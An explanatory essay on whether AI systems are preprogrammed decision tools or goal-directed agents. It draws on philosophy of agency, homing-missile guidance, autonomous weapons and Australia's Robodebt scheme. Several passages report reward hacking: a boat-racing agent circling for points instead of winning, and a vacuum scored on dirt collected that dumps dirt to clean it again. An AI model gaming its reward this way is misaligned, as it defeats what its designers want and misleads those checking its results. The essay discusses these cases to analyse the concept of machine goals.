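# Are current AI systems automated decision tools or agents with goals?

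## The claim that AI is preprogrammed decision-making, and the terms needed to test it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people once thought needed human judgement, such as filtering mail, scoring loan applications, playing chess, answering questions and writing programs. Much of it is automated decision-making, in which a machine reaches decisions with little or no human judgement in the individual case. Writers disagree about whether it is ever more than that. Some hold that an AI system is a decision tool, which carries out what people have put into it and has no more purpose of its own than a guided missile. Others reply that nobody writes modern systems line by line, that their makers often cannot predict them, and that some of them pursue goals nobody gave them. If so, those systems are agents, meaning systems that select actions to achieve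 a goal.

Part of the disagreement is about terminology. The philosopher Vincent Müller's *Philosophy of AI* mentions occasional proposals to replace the term "AI" with "decision-support machines" or "automation", an idea that goes back to the Lighthill Report, a 1973 British review of the field. The answer also matters in practice, because if a system only carries out what people put into it, anyone worried about its behaviour should focus on those people.

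### The case for the tool view

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, drew that conclusion in a 2023 essay for the Internet Governance Project. He argues that designers and operators give a machine its purpose, as when a guided missile homes in on the target its user has designated. (Others have used similar weapons to argue the reverse, including a 1943 paper that discussed target-seeking torpedoes and the physicist Max Tegmark, who discussed a heat-seeking missile.) Machines have no values, Mueller says, so people must tell them what to value and how much. Even when an autonomous weapon picks out and kills a person without a human making the final decision, he holds that the moral and legal responsibility stays with the people who built the machinery and supplied the "target profile" it searches for.

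Mueller took the argument further in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), published in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. According to Georgia Tech's summary of the article, people always direct or train AI towards a goal, and when a system seems to disregard its instructions, it is because the instructions are inconsistent. His example is a boat-racing video game in which the AI player got more points by circling the course than by winning the race. Mueller calls this a glitch in the reward structure and says computer scientists can reprogram a machine that does the wrong thing.

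Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, reached a similar view by a different argument in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), on the blog Computational Complexity. Fortnow thinks of computing as a Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of a computer, which follows simple instructions and uses input and memory to produce output. Fortnow argues that such a machine wants nothing, and that although its behaviour may be too complex for anyone to work out from the code (Rice's theorem makes this precise), failing to understand an algorithm is not evidence that it has desires. If an AI system seems to pursue a goal, Fortnow writes, that is "a property of its training and not evidence of independent agency".

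Put together, and in its strongest form, the argument runs as follows.

1. A computer does nothing except carry out instructions on its input and memory.
2. People supply the instructions, and with them the objective, either directly or by choosing what to train the system towards.
3. Only a living thing, one that acts to preserve itself and can reproduce, can value anything or have a purpose of its own.
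4. No existing computer is alive in that sense.
5. So no existing AI system has a purpose of its own, and what looks like one is a product of its instructions and training.
6. So when a system does something unwelcome, the fault lies in what people specified, and people can put it right.

Only Mueller uses premise 3, which Fortnow's argument does not need. It is also the least useful premise for predicting what a given system will do. If only living things can have values by definition, no discovery about a machine could count against the premise, but we also can't use it to predict whether the machine will steer towards an outcome its makers did not want, as the boat did.

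Premise 1 is true but proves less than it seems to. One reader who replied to Fortnow asked whether human brains do anything fundamentally different from computation. If they do not, a system can be correctly described as following simple instructions and still have desires at some higher level of description. The remark about training has a similar gap. A dog fetches sticks because someone trained it to, but it still wants the stick, so showing that a goal came from training does not show that the system lacks the goal.

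That leaves premise 2, and nearly the whole argument depends on it. People do supply something, but what they supply when they write a program is very different from what they supply when they train one.

### Written rules and learned rules

A written rule is a decision procedure that a person specified step by step. For example, a mail filter might put a message in the junk folder if the sender is unknown and the message has more than two links. Anyone who reads the rule can say why a message went where it did.

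A learned rule is a decision procedure that comes out of adjusting numbers to fit data or reward, and no person specified it. Suppose the filter instead computes a score, s = w₁ × links + w₂ × unknown, where "links" is the number of links in the message and "unknown" is 1 for a stranger and 0 for anyone in the address book. A score above 0.5 means junk. The numbers w₁ and w₂ are the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the filter does. Training is the process that sets them. It begins with arbitrary weights, say 0.1 and 0.2, and a pile of messages that people have already marked 1 for junk or 0 for wanted. The first message has three links, comes from a stranger and carries the mark 1. Its score is 0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.5, which is too low. The training program measures the error as E = (s − 1)², works out how E would change if each weight rose a little, and moves each weight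 a small step the other way:

w ← w − η × ∂E/∂w

With a step size η of 0.01, the weights become 0.13 and 0.21, and the same message now scores 0.60. The program repeats this over thousands of messages. A person wrote the formula, the measure of error and the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the program calculated the weights themselves.

When a model has only two weights, a person can read its rule from the numbers. Large models have billions of weights arranged in layers, which makes it difficult to tell from their inner workings why they gave a particular output. This difficulty is called opacity.

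Reinforcement learning can train a system when there are no correct answers to learn from, which is often the case. The system acts, a program gives the result a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This produces a policy, a mapping from what the system observes to what it does. In *Machine learning, functions and goals*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that a system trained this way learns to exploit the way its outputs affect its later inputs. A filter trained on labelled examples has no opportunity to learn this, so Butlin concludes that only the system trained by reward is an agent.

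What a person rewards can also differ from what they want. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the classic example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. A vacuum cleaner scored by the amount of dirt it picks up in a shift can get the best score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt back out and cleaning it again.

A language model is a model trained to predict the next piece of text. Given some words, it computes a probability for each possible next piece (a token, usually a word or part of one); software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers usually train it further, to act as an assistant. Put such a model in a loop with tools, memory and a task, so that it acts over many steps, and the result is a software agent. Joyce Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of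 Michigan working paper, stress that pre-programmed rules play no part in the initial training of these models, which consists of a fairly generic learning procedure and a great deal of data. They judge the old saying that a program can yield only what people built into it to be increasingly out of date. (It was already in dispute around 1960, when Arthur Samuel and Norbert Wiener differed over a checkers program.)

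Mueller describes AI as a combination of computing power, algorithms and training data, and he treats choosing the objective as telling the machine what to value. He therefore isn't claiming that somebody typed in every decision, so "preprogrammed" needs another definition.

### Four meanings of "preprogrammed"

The word can mean at least four things, and they come apart.

"Preprogrammed" can mean *determined*, so that the input and the program together allow only one output. A trained mail filter is determined in this sense because it always gives the same message the same score, but no person wrote the rule it uses to score messages.

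"Preprogrammed" can mean *written*, in the sense that a person specified the rule. For example, a person can write every line of a short program that computes the digits of pi and still not know the ten-thousandth digit until the program prints it.

"Preprogrammed" can mean *foreseen*, meaning that a person knew in advance what the system would do. Chai and Railton describe a robotic vacuum cleaner that wanders around a room, learns a map of it and switches itself on when dust builds up. Its makers foresaw all of this in general, though not every turn. The machine still changes with use as it updates its map.

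"Preprogrammed" can also mean *frozen*, so that the system does not change once in use. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that a policy learned by reward generally stays as it was when training stopped, even if its actions begin to have different effects. A typical chatbot's weights likewise stay fixed during a conversation. But the software usually picks each token at random, with some tokens more likely than others, so the same question can get different answers from the same weights.

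Being determined doesn't make a system a mere tool, since people may be determined too. Being frozen is an engineering choice that a developer could reverse. The tool view is reassuring because it implies the other two properties, that a person wrote the rule, so someone can read and correct it, and that a person foresaw the behaviour, so someone chose it. But people can set a system's goal without writing the rule it follows. Mueller, for example, calls an autonomous weapon "pre-programmed" because people supply the target profile. If the weapon recognises targets with a trained image model, nobody wrote the rule that decides whether a shape in the camera image matches that profile.

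### Goals, thin and thick

"Goal" also needs a definition. In the thin sense, a goal is an end state that a system's behaviour reliably moves towards, correcting for disturbances. A thermostat has a goal in this sense because it turns the heating up when an open window cools the room. The social scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi had a similar idea in mind in 1995 when he called an agent's behaviour "goal-oriented" towards a certain state of the world. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) lists his definition alongside several competing ones.

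In the thick sense, a goal is an end that the system itself represents and wants, or has adopted as its own. Vincent Müller asks whether a nonliving system could have "real goals", which would have value for the system itself and which it would recognise as important after reflection, but he leaves the question open. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) draws the same distinction. Its working definition is thin and allows any agent to have any goal, while stronger definitions require the goal to be intrinsic in some way, for instance by being in the agent's own interest. A car's navigation system falls between the thin and thick senses. It represents its end, since it stores the destination and plans a route to it, but nobody supposes that it wants to get there.

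Premise 3 of the tool argument is about thick goals, but most worries about what a system will do apply even if it has only thin ones. Much of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from people using "goals" in these two different senses.

On one account, a system has a goal if it corrects its course towards an end state. This is easy to test by pushing the system off course and watching what it does, but the account may be too broad, since a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom whenever it is nudged. Chai and Railton exclude such cases by asking whether the behaviour is best explained as the use of outside information and internal resources to accomplish a task. In their example, a grain of sand in a current fails this test even if it traces the same path as a swimming larva.

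The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a different test, based on how we predict what a system will do. We can predict its behavior from its physics (the physical stance), from what its makers built it to do (the design stance), or by treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would be sensible for it to do given those (the intentional stance). Nobody can predict a chess computer's next move by tracing its electrical currents, and few people could do so by reading its code, but any chess player can assume that it "wants" to win and predict that it will take an undefended queen. On Dennett's view, if the intentional stance works reliably and nothing simpler works as well, there is no further fact about whether the system "really" has desires. We don't need the intentional stance for a thermostat, because knowing its design is enough to predict what it will do.

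One of Fortnow's readers made this point to him, suggesting that flattery and other agent-like habits push us towards the intentional stance with language models. Fortnow's post had already given a sort of reply, that treating computational systems as agents "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". That seems a fair warning about explanation, but it is a weak objection to using the metaphor for prediction, at least where the mechanism is opaque and the predictions are correct.

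Others hold that a system has a goal only if it contains internal states that work as beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) considers the philosopher Jerry Fodor's version of this view. For Fodor, these states must be about something, so that they can be true or false, satisfied or not; they must have causes and effects; and they must largely fit ordinary generalisations, such as that people who want something and believe an action will get it tend to take that action. The paper concludes that language agents, systems that keep their plans and observations as English sentences and act on them, meet these conditions. It acknowledges that this conclusion depends on the theory. A philosopher who ties belief to the particular way human psychology works may not accept it, since these systems are built so differently inside.

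In *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), Hong Yu Wong compares the disagreement over method to the difference between field biology and physiology. Some researchers study agency as a field biologist would study a new species, from behaviour alone, while others look for the underlying mechanism, as a physiologist would. The tests of correction and prediction fit the first approach. Questions about whether a system has beliefs and desires, or represents its goal, belong to the second.

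### The trouble with "agent"

Computer scientists have long used "agent" much more broadly than this. Russell and Norvig apply the word to "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment" through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as a motor or a screen. Mathematically, an agent's behaviour is a function f: P* → A, which assigns an action to every possible history of percepts. *Intelligent agents*, a set of lecture slides Andrea Roli adapted from their book, lists humans, robots and thermostats as agents.

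One obvious objection is that this definition would include a toaster, which senses heat or time and acts by popping up the bread. If any input counts as perceiving and any output as acting, it includes every program. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, offered a formal definition meant to exclude ordinary programs. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) accepts that a thermostat qualifies under the traditional definition and observes that people who work with language models now use "agent" more narrowly. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) says that most people would not want to call a thermostat a true agent.

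Russell and Norvig mean the notion of an agent as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and everything else. They say one could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" on perceiving "2 + 2 =", but would learn hardly anything by doing so. This weakens the toaster objection. It also means that nobody can cite the textbook against Mueller. Wong complains that the field has rested on "the entirely undefended premise that artificial systems are agents".

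Their notion of autonomy is more useful here. They say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Some animals have little autonomy by this measure. The female sphex wasp drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, then comes out and drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, she drags it back and checks again, and she will repeat this dozens of times if it keeps being moved. The wasp is alive and so, for Mueller, capable of valuing things, yet her behavior is highly preprogrammed. Being alive is therefore different from being flexible, and "preprogrammed" describes a lack of flexibility.

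Many recent writers no longer look for a single line between tools and agents. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes a system by a profile that covers goal-directedness, autonomy, planning, direct effects on the world and acting for reasons. Chai and Railton use seven capacities, including representation, expectation and learning, and place a motion-sensitive light switch near the bottom. They concede to the tool view that, for now, people mostly set the end goals and the system works out the sub-goals and plans. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) calls such a system an "agent-for", meaning one that acts for a purpose that matters to somebody else. An estate agent fits that description but is also an agent in the thick sense of having purposes of their own, so serving another's purpose cannot by itself show that a system has none.

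The sensible course is to keep "agent" for systems that select actions for the sake of a goal, and to say each time whether the goal is thin or thick. Four questions then do most of the work that "preprogrammed" and "agent" do badly:

1. Who wrote the rule? It may be a person, or it may have come out of training.
2. Who set the goal? It may be the designer, the user, whoever chose the reward, or nobody.
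3. Is the goal represented inside the system, in some state that stands for the end and affects what the system does?
4. Could anyone have foreseen the behaviour?

Russell and Norvig's simplest machine, an imaginary vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, is a good first test of these terms. Its one rule is to suck if its square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. Russell and Norvig wrote the rule and set the goal of a clean floor. The machine has that goal in the thin sense, because if someone dirties a square, it will clean it again. But nothing inside it represents a clean floor, and anyone can work out on paper that once both squares are clean, it will keep moving between them needlessly.

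## Guided missiles: machines built to reach a target

A guided missile can change course after launch. A homing missile steers using a sensor in its nose, called the seeker, which detects the target by its engine heat, its radar echo, its own radar transmissions or an ordinary camera image. Homing torpedoes work the same way under water, usually by sound. Milton Mueller compared AI to a homing missile to show that a machine's purpose comes from people. Homing is simple enough to describe completely, so the comparison is worth taking literally.

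### How homing works

A guided missile's seeker measures the direction of the target, a computer converts the measurement into a steering command, and the fins turn the missile. The turn changes the seeker's next measurement, and the loop repeats many times a second until the missile hits or misses.

The obvious steering rule is to keep the nose pointed at the target. Against a target crossing in front, this produces a long curved chase that ends behind the target, with the hardest turns at the end. Most homing missiles use some version of proportional navigation instead. The idea comes from a fact sailors know well: if another ship stays on the same bearing while it gets closer, the two ships are going to collide. A missile is therefore on a collision course if the line of sight, the straight line from missile to target, stops rotating while the distance shrinks. The textbook law is

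a = N × V × ω

Here ω is the rate at which the line of sight rotates, in radians per second. V is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance shrinks. N is a constant the designers choose, usually between 3 and 5. The result, a, is the sideways acceleration the missile should produce, in the direction the line is rotating.

Suppose the target is 5,000 metres away, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second, the line of sight is rotating at ω = 0.01 radians per second (a little over half a degree) and N is 4. The commanded acceleration is 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 40 metres per second squared, about four times the acceleration of gravity. If the target flies straight on, the missile's turn slows the rotation. A tenth of a second later, ω is about 0.0096 and the command is 38.4. By the time the distance has halved, ω has fallen to a quarter of its original value and the command is 10. If the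 target turns, ω rises again and so does the command.

An artillery shell gets no signal from its target after firing, so the gunners have to predict the target's position before they fire. If a shell needs five seconds to reach an aircraft flying at 150 metres per second, they must aim 750 metres ahead of it. A pilot who starts a hard 3 g turn just as the gun fires will be about 360 metres from the predicted point when the shell gets there, and nothing can correct the error.

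According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried during the Second World War to build a device that would predict from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be when the shell arrived. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as narrowing the gap between the current state and an intended one.

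### A torpedo with "intrinsic" purpose

Wiener and Bigelow set out that idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943). They consider only what an object does to its surroundings and what the surroundings do to it, and deliberately leave out how the object is built. They define behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, and divide it in four steps.

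1. Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive.
2. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event. A roulette wheel is built to have no purpose in this sense. A clock runs in an orderly way, but there is no final condition towards which it runs.
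3. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify it along the way. A snake's strike at a frog probably doesn't, because it is over before a nerve signal could travel from the eye to the muscles.
4. Feedback behaviour is predictive if it extrapolates the path of the goal. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, whereas a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes prediction of a higher order, since the thrower has to foresee the path of the stone as well.

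A target-seeking torpedo is active and purposeful, and it uses feedback. Rosenblueth and colleagues call such machines "intrinsically purposeful" and contrast them with a gun, which someone can fire either for a purpose or at random. "Intrinsically" means only that seeking the target is part of how the torpedo operates. It doesn't mean that the torpedo came up with the goal or cares about it, so the paper is compatible with Mueller's claim that designers and users supply the purpose.

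The paper illustrates the usefulness of this kind of description with an example of feedback going wrong. A machine that follows a moving light may overshoot, correct too far the other way, and swing wider each time until it misses the light altogether. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, do something very similar when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. Applying the same analysis to the machine and the patient led to the hypothesis that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

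However, two systems can behave alike when only one of them represents where its target will be, and looking only from outside can miss this difference. A missile under proportional navigation flies towards a point ahead of its target, as the cat does, but the formula above contains no forecast. It uses the present closing speed and rotation of the line of sight, and the lead over the target follows from the geometry.

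The paper's most useful point for the argument about AI is that behaviour can be both purposeful and deterministic. Scientists had grown suspicious of purposes because explaining something by its purpose seemed to put the cause after the effect, as if a future collision could make a missile turn now. With feedback, the present rotation of the line of sight turns the missile, and the collision comes later as a result. Purposeful behaviour, as the paper defines it, "is not opposed to determinism, but to non-teleology", that is, to behaviour not controlled by feedback from a goal. The missile in the worked example homed even though every command was calculated from the measurements by multiplication. So a machine can have a goal in the thin sense even if, as Lance Fortnow stresses, it only follows instructions.

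### Tegmark, Taylor and Jonas on whether the goal is real

In the Future of Life Institute's *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the physicist Max Tegmark writes that machines can have goals in a narrow sense, since a heat-seeking missile's behaviour is "most economically explained as a goal to hit a target". He argues that someone chased by such a missile would hardly be reassured to hear that "machines can't have goals", because its steering threatens them whether or not it experiences any sense of purpose.

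That seems right about the danger, but "most economically explained" needs a qualification. A pilot who knows only that the missile's goal is to hit the aircraft can predict that an ordinary turn will not shake it off. If the pilot also knows how the seeker works, they can predict that a flare might draw the missile away, because simpler heat seekers can't distinguish a flare from an engine. In Dennett's terms, the pilot can predict more here from the design stance than from the intentional stance.

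The flare also shows how hard it can be to say what the missile's goal is. The designers wanted it to hit aircraft, but it steers towards a source of heat, and this difference affects where it goes only when somebody drops a flare.

The philosopher Richard Taylor doubted that the 1943 definitions picked out purpose at all. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he observed that by their definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object would be behaving if other things moved around it. This objection is minor, because the 1943 paper itself calls the term too broad until it is narrowed, and a still object is not active. His complaint about the word "correlation", which the paper uses to define a final condition, is more serious. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so a torpedo that misses and sinks is correlated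 with the seabed, though nobody thinks it was trying to get there.

He also gave the counterexample of a torpedo attached to a ship by a cable that pulls it in. The torpedo reaches the ship, and the cable corrects any disturbance on the way, yet it seems absurd to credit the torpedo with a purpose.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper. They thought some of his difficulties were merely verbal. Their best argument was an example, which *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, uses as an epigraph. In it, a car is following a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if suitable sensors and controls, rather than a human, were driving it.

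Whether a human or a machine is driving makes very little difference to the man on the road, which is the point Tegmark made half a century later. It would make some difference to an analyst, however, because two drivers can behave identically up to now and still differ in what they would do next. A human driver might lose their nerve, or recognise the man and stop.

The cable is easier to deal with. A towed torpedo is passive by the 1943 classification, because the ship supplies the energy. A motor that let the torpedo wind itself in would get round that, but the cable would still drag it to the ship by force, whereas a homing torpedo receives only a faint sound, which exerts no useful pull, and uses it to direct its own power. The 1943 paper required signals from the goal, so excluding the cable is consistent with it. The thin sense of "goal" needs the same condition, that the corrections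 depend on information about the end state, which also rules out the marble in the bowl.

Taylor gave his own account of purpose only after his opponents complained that he had left it out. He explained purpose in terms of belief and desire, in a sense loose enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having "believed" it would hold. A torpedo presumably has no purpose by that standard, but the two sides were defining different things, since Rosenblueth and Wiener had a good account of thin goals and Taylor was asking about thick ones.

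The philosopher Hans Jonas drew the same distinction in a critique of cybernetics, Wiener's name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The critique appeared in the early 1950s and later in Jonas's book *The Phenomenon of Life*. Jonas imagines a torpedo with a human pilot inside. The purpose belongs to the pilot, and the torpedo is the instrument. He then replaces the pilot with a regulator that connects the sensors to the rudder. He sees no reason to think that the purpose has passed to the regulator, which is just one more part, or to the torpedo as a whole, which still serves somebody's purpose without having one of its own.

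Jonas thought that a guided missile lacks needs. An organism has to keep drawing matter and energy from its surroundings or it will cease to exist, so what happens to it matters to it. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, reconstruct this argument and identify metabolism as the concept Jonas uses to mark out beings that act for purposes. They also attribute to him the argument that, given evolution, it is implausible that only humans act for purposes. He accepted that there is purpose in nature but thought the cyberneticists defined it too broadly.

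This is a fuller version of premise 3 of the tool argument, that only living things can have purposes of their own. It fits missiles well, since a missile does nothing to keep itself going and destroys itself when it succeeds. It is less secure as a claim about all machines. The torpedo example shows that having a purpose takes more than steering towards something, but it doesn't show that only metabolism could supply the rest. Jonas thought we recognise purpose in other living things because we are alive ourselves and know from experience what it is to need something. That gives us no way to test whether a machine has something comparable. Some theoretical biologists, including Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, have since tried to explain in mechanical terms what makes organisms special. They describe organisms as systems whose parts constrain and maintain one another and so keep the whole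 going. If that account is correct, an organism differs from a torpedo in how it is organised, and whether anyone could build a machine with the organism's kind of organisation is an engineering question.

The missile therefore shows that a machine can have a thin goal even though people designed it, other people chose the target, and every movement follows from a fixed law. It also shows no sign of wanting anything, so persistent pursuit isn't enough to infer a desire. But neither a missile nor a thermostat can show that no machine wants anything. Mueller is right about where the missile's purpose comes from. Whether the same is true of a system with a learned rule, or one that models its own situation, depends on facts about that system that don't apply to the missile.

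### Written and learned rules in weapons

Some missiles no longer need a person to choose their target. Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that can select and attack targets without human input at the time, and armed forces have had them for decades. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) counts even mines among them, along with anti-radar missiles such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy, and describes the early systems as "comparatively simple and constrained".

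Many older automated defences follow written rules. The Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, compares the speed and course of an approaching object with set criteria. A much simplified rule might be to fire if an object is approaching faster than 200 metres per second and is on course to come within 100 metres of the ship. An officer can read that rule, see that it does not distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, and keep the gun switched off when friendly aircraft are nearby.

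During the 1991 Gulf War, the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of radar decoys released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some of the rounds struck the Missouri. People had written the rules the Phalanx followed, but nobody had intended it to hit the Missouri.

Some newer seekers use learned rules. For the Cheongeom, an anti-tank missile made by the South Korean company Hanwha Aerospace, developers trained a neural network (a model made of layers of adjustable weights) on more than 800,000 frames of target images. Wood and colleagues report that the missile can use this network to lock on to a stationary target in an emergency, without the operator's intervention. In a seeker of this general kind, the network takes in the brightness of each point in the camera image and outputs where, if anywhere, a target is. A written steering law, proportional navigation, can then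 guide the missile to something that no written rule identified.

The division matters when something goes wrong. Engineers can calculate how the steering law will respond to any movement of the target, but they can't calculate in the same way how a network will classify a tank half covered in snow, or a tractor that resembles one from above. They have to test the network on many images and hope that the tests resemble the battlefield. If it fails, they have no faulty line of code to correct, so they must retrain it on better examples and test it again. Mueller is still right that people supply the target profile, but this gives us less reason to share his confidence that they can simply reprogram a misbehaving machine.

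It is hard to judge whether 800,000 frames is enough, because the number doesn't show how many kinds of vehicle, weather and camouflage the images include, or how often the missile picks the wrong object in trials. *Stop Saying "AI"* calculates that the frames would last about nine and a quarter hours as cinema film, at 24 frames a second, or 3.7 hours at 60 frames a second, and asks whether less than ten hours of footage can make a weapon reliable. The comparison is probably unfair. Successive frames of a film are nearly identical, whereas the article accepts that the developers probably chose still frames with care. A varied collection of 800,000 pictures could teach a network far more than nine hours of continuous film.

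Weapons vary in how much of the job they automate. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a "last mile" module that keeps a drone on its target if jamming cuts the link to the operator. The German company Helsing went much further, giving its Centaur system full control of a Saab Gripen fighter in a test of air combat against another Gripen with a human pilot. A person stayed on board Centaur's plane to supervise. Helsing trained Centaur by reinforcement learning and says it can acquire decades of virtual combat experience in 24 hours. The manoeuvres of such a system come from a learned policy, whereas the designers of proportional navigation wrote the rule for turning themselves. People still chose what Centaur's training rewarded.

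### The case for naming the system

The homing torpedo, the Cheongeom and Centaur all steer themselves, but they differ in who wrote the rule they follow. Differences of roughly this kind lead Wood and colleagues to argue that people should mostly stop making claims about "AI" as such. They go through military uses from target selection to aircraft maintenance and office paperwork, and find that an objection to one system often doesn't apply to another. Facial recognition, for example, raises worries about ethnic bias in how it treats people's looks. A program that transcribes intercepted radio traffic raises few of those worries, but it may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. They cite the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who likens AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, which made many different machines possible. On this view, whether "AI" is acceptable in war is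 too general a question, as it would be for electricity.

In the published article, Wood and colleagues make an exception for law. Regulations and the laws of war need terms that fix their scope, and a broad word like "AI" may be unavoidable there, or even useful. Their February 2026 preprint was stricter, holding that "at no point" should anyone discuss, criticise or try to regulate AI as such. The later version is more sensible, since a legislature that had to name every system separately would always lag behind new ones. Wood and colleagues still want the broad term dropped as soon as the discussion reaches a particular type of system, use or problem.

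Their advice can be taken too far, because some claims are precise even though they cover a whole class of systems. For example, no person specified the rule used by a seeker with a trained network or by a trained credit score, so any conclusion that follows from that fact applies to both. The article allows for this when it concedes that some aspects of development and training matter across several overlapping approaches. A claim can sensibly cover one missile or every system with a learned rule, but rarely everything that somebody has called AI.

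The article's working definition of AI, taken from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, is an engineered system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and can, among other things, learn from data and improve its own behaviour. A heat-seeking missile with a fixed steering law learns nothing, so the most popular comparison for AI isn't AI by this definition. Calling the objectives "human-defined" also assumes that people set them, which is one of the points in dispute. That assumption may be harmless in a statute, but in an argument about whether a trained system can end up with a goal nobody gave it, it would settle the question before anyone had examined the system.

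## Benefit and credit decisions: written rules and learned scores

A program that decides on benefits or loans usually takes in a person's records, produces an answer and moves on to the next person, without checking whether the answer brought any particular result closer. It therefore lacks even the thin sort of goal that a homing missile has when it corrects its course toward a target, although the people who run the program have goals. The phrase "automated decision-making" fits these programs better than it fits anything else people call AI. Some follow rules that officials wrote, and others follow rules learned from past cases.

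### Robodebt

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid social security benefits. A person's benefit for each fortnight depends on their income in that fortnight, but the tax office held only what employers had reported, which was often one figure for a whole financial year. A program compared the employers' figures with what each recipient had declared. If the two disagreed, and the recipient failed to explain the difference or simply confirmed the employer's total, the program divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and calculated a debt from the result.

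Take someone who earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, at A$2,000 a fortnight, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half. If the employer has given the whole year as the period of employment, averaging assigns the person

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight, including the 13 in which they earned nothing. Now suppose, to keep the figures simple, that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$150. For an income y above that threshold, the benefit due is

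B(y) = 550 − 0.5 × (y − 150), but never less than zero.

The recipient had no income while claiming, so they were due the full A$550 and received it. On the averaged income of A$1,000, they would have been due only A$125. The program calculates an overpayment of A$425 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,525 in total, although the recipient owes nothing. A 10 per cent penalty, which Robodebt often added, would raise the claimed debt to A$6,077.50.

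Averaging can also produce a false debt for someone who stayed on the benefit system all year and declared every dollar. With the same earnings, that person was entitled to nothing in the 13 fortnights they worked and A$7,150 over the other 13. Averaging puts the year's entitlement at 26 × A$125 = A$3,250, which creates a false debt of A$3,900. This happens because a benefit can't fall below zero. Earning A$2,000 in one fortnight reduces the recipient's benefit by only A$550, but averaging moves the surplus earnings into fortnights with no earnings, where they reduce the benefit further.

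The method gives the right answer for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the royal commission into the scheme, explained in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have such steady earnings. Students are especially unlikely to, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

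The government had matched tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt. According to the commission's report, as reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), compliance officers used to review about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and ask employers for details. They used averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement. From September 2016 the department sent out 20,000 letters a week, and recipients had to prove the figures wrong, sometimes for work they had done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. By late January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system, 99,404 of them, had debts based on averaging.

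The commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had ample warning. In late 2014, government lawyers advised that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. In trials the next year, only about 40 per cent of recipients made contact, so officials could reasonably have expected the automated system to average the income of most people it wrote to. The proposal that went to Cabinet omitted averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

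Other faults probably surprised everyone. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it counted some earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name across the two sets of records. A programmer could find and correct these faults, but the false debts from averaging arose because the program did exactly what its designers had specified.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government collected roughly A$751 million from 381,000 of them and continued the scheme despite legal advice and many tribunal decisions against averaging. It later refunded or cancelled debts, and in 2021 it agreed to pay about A$112 million more. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation and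 up to A$73.5 million in costs. The new settlement also covers some people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

About 125,000 people have registered, as Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, so an equal split would give each less than A$3,800. Many will take a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750. In *New robodebt class action settlement*, Services Australia says it expects fixed payments to be made from October 2026 to March 2027 and payments for individually assessed claims to start in mid-2028.

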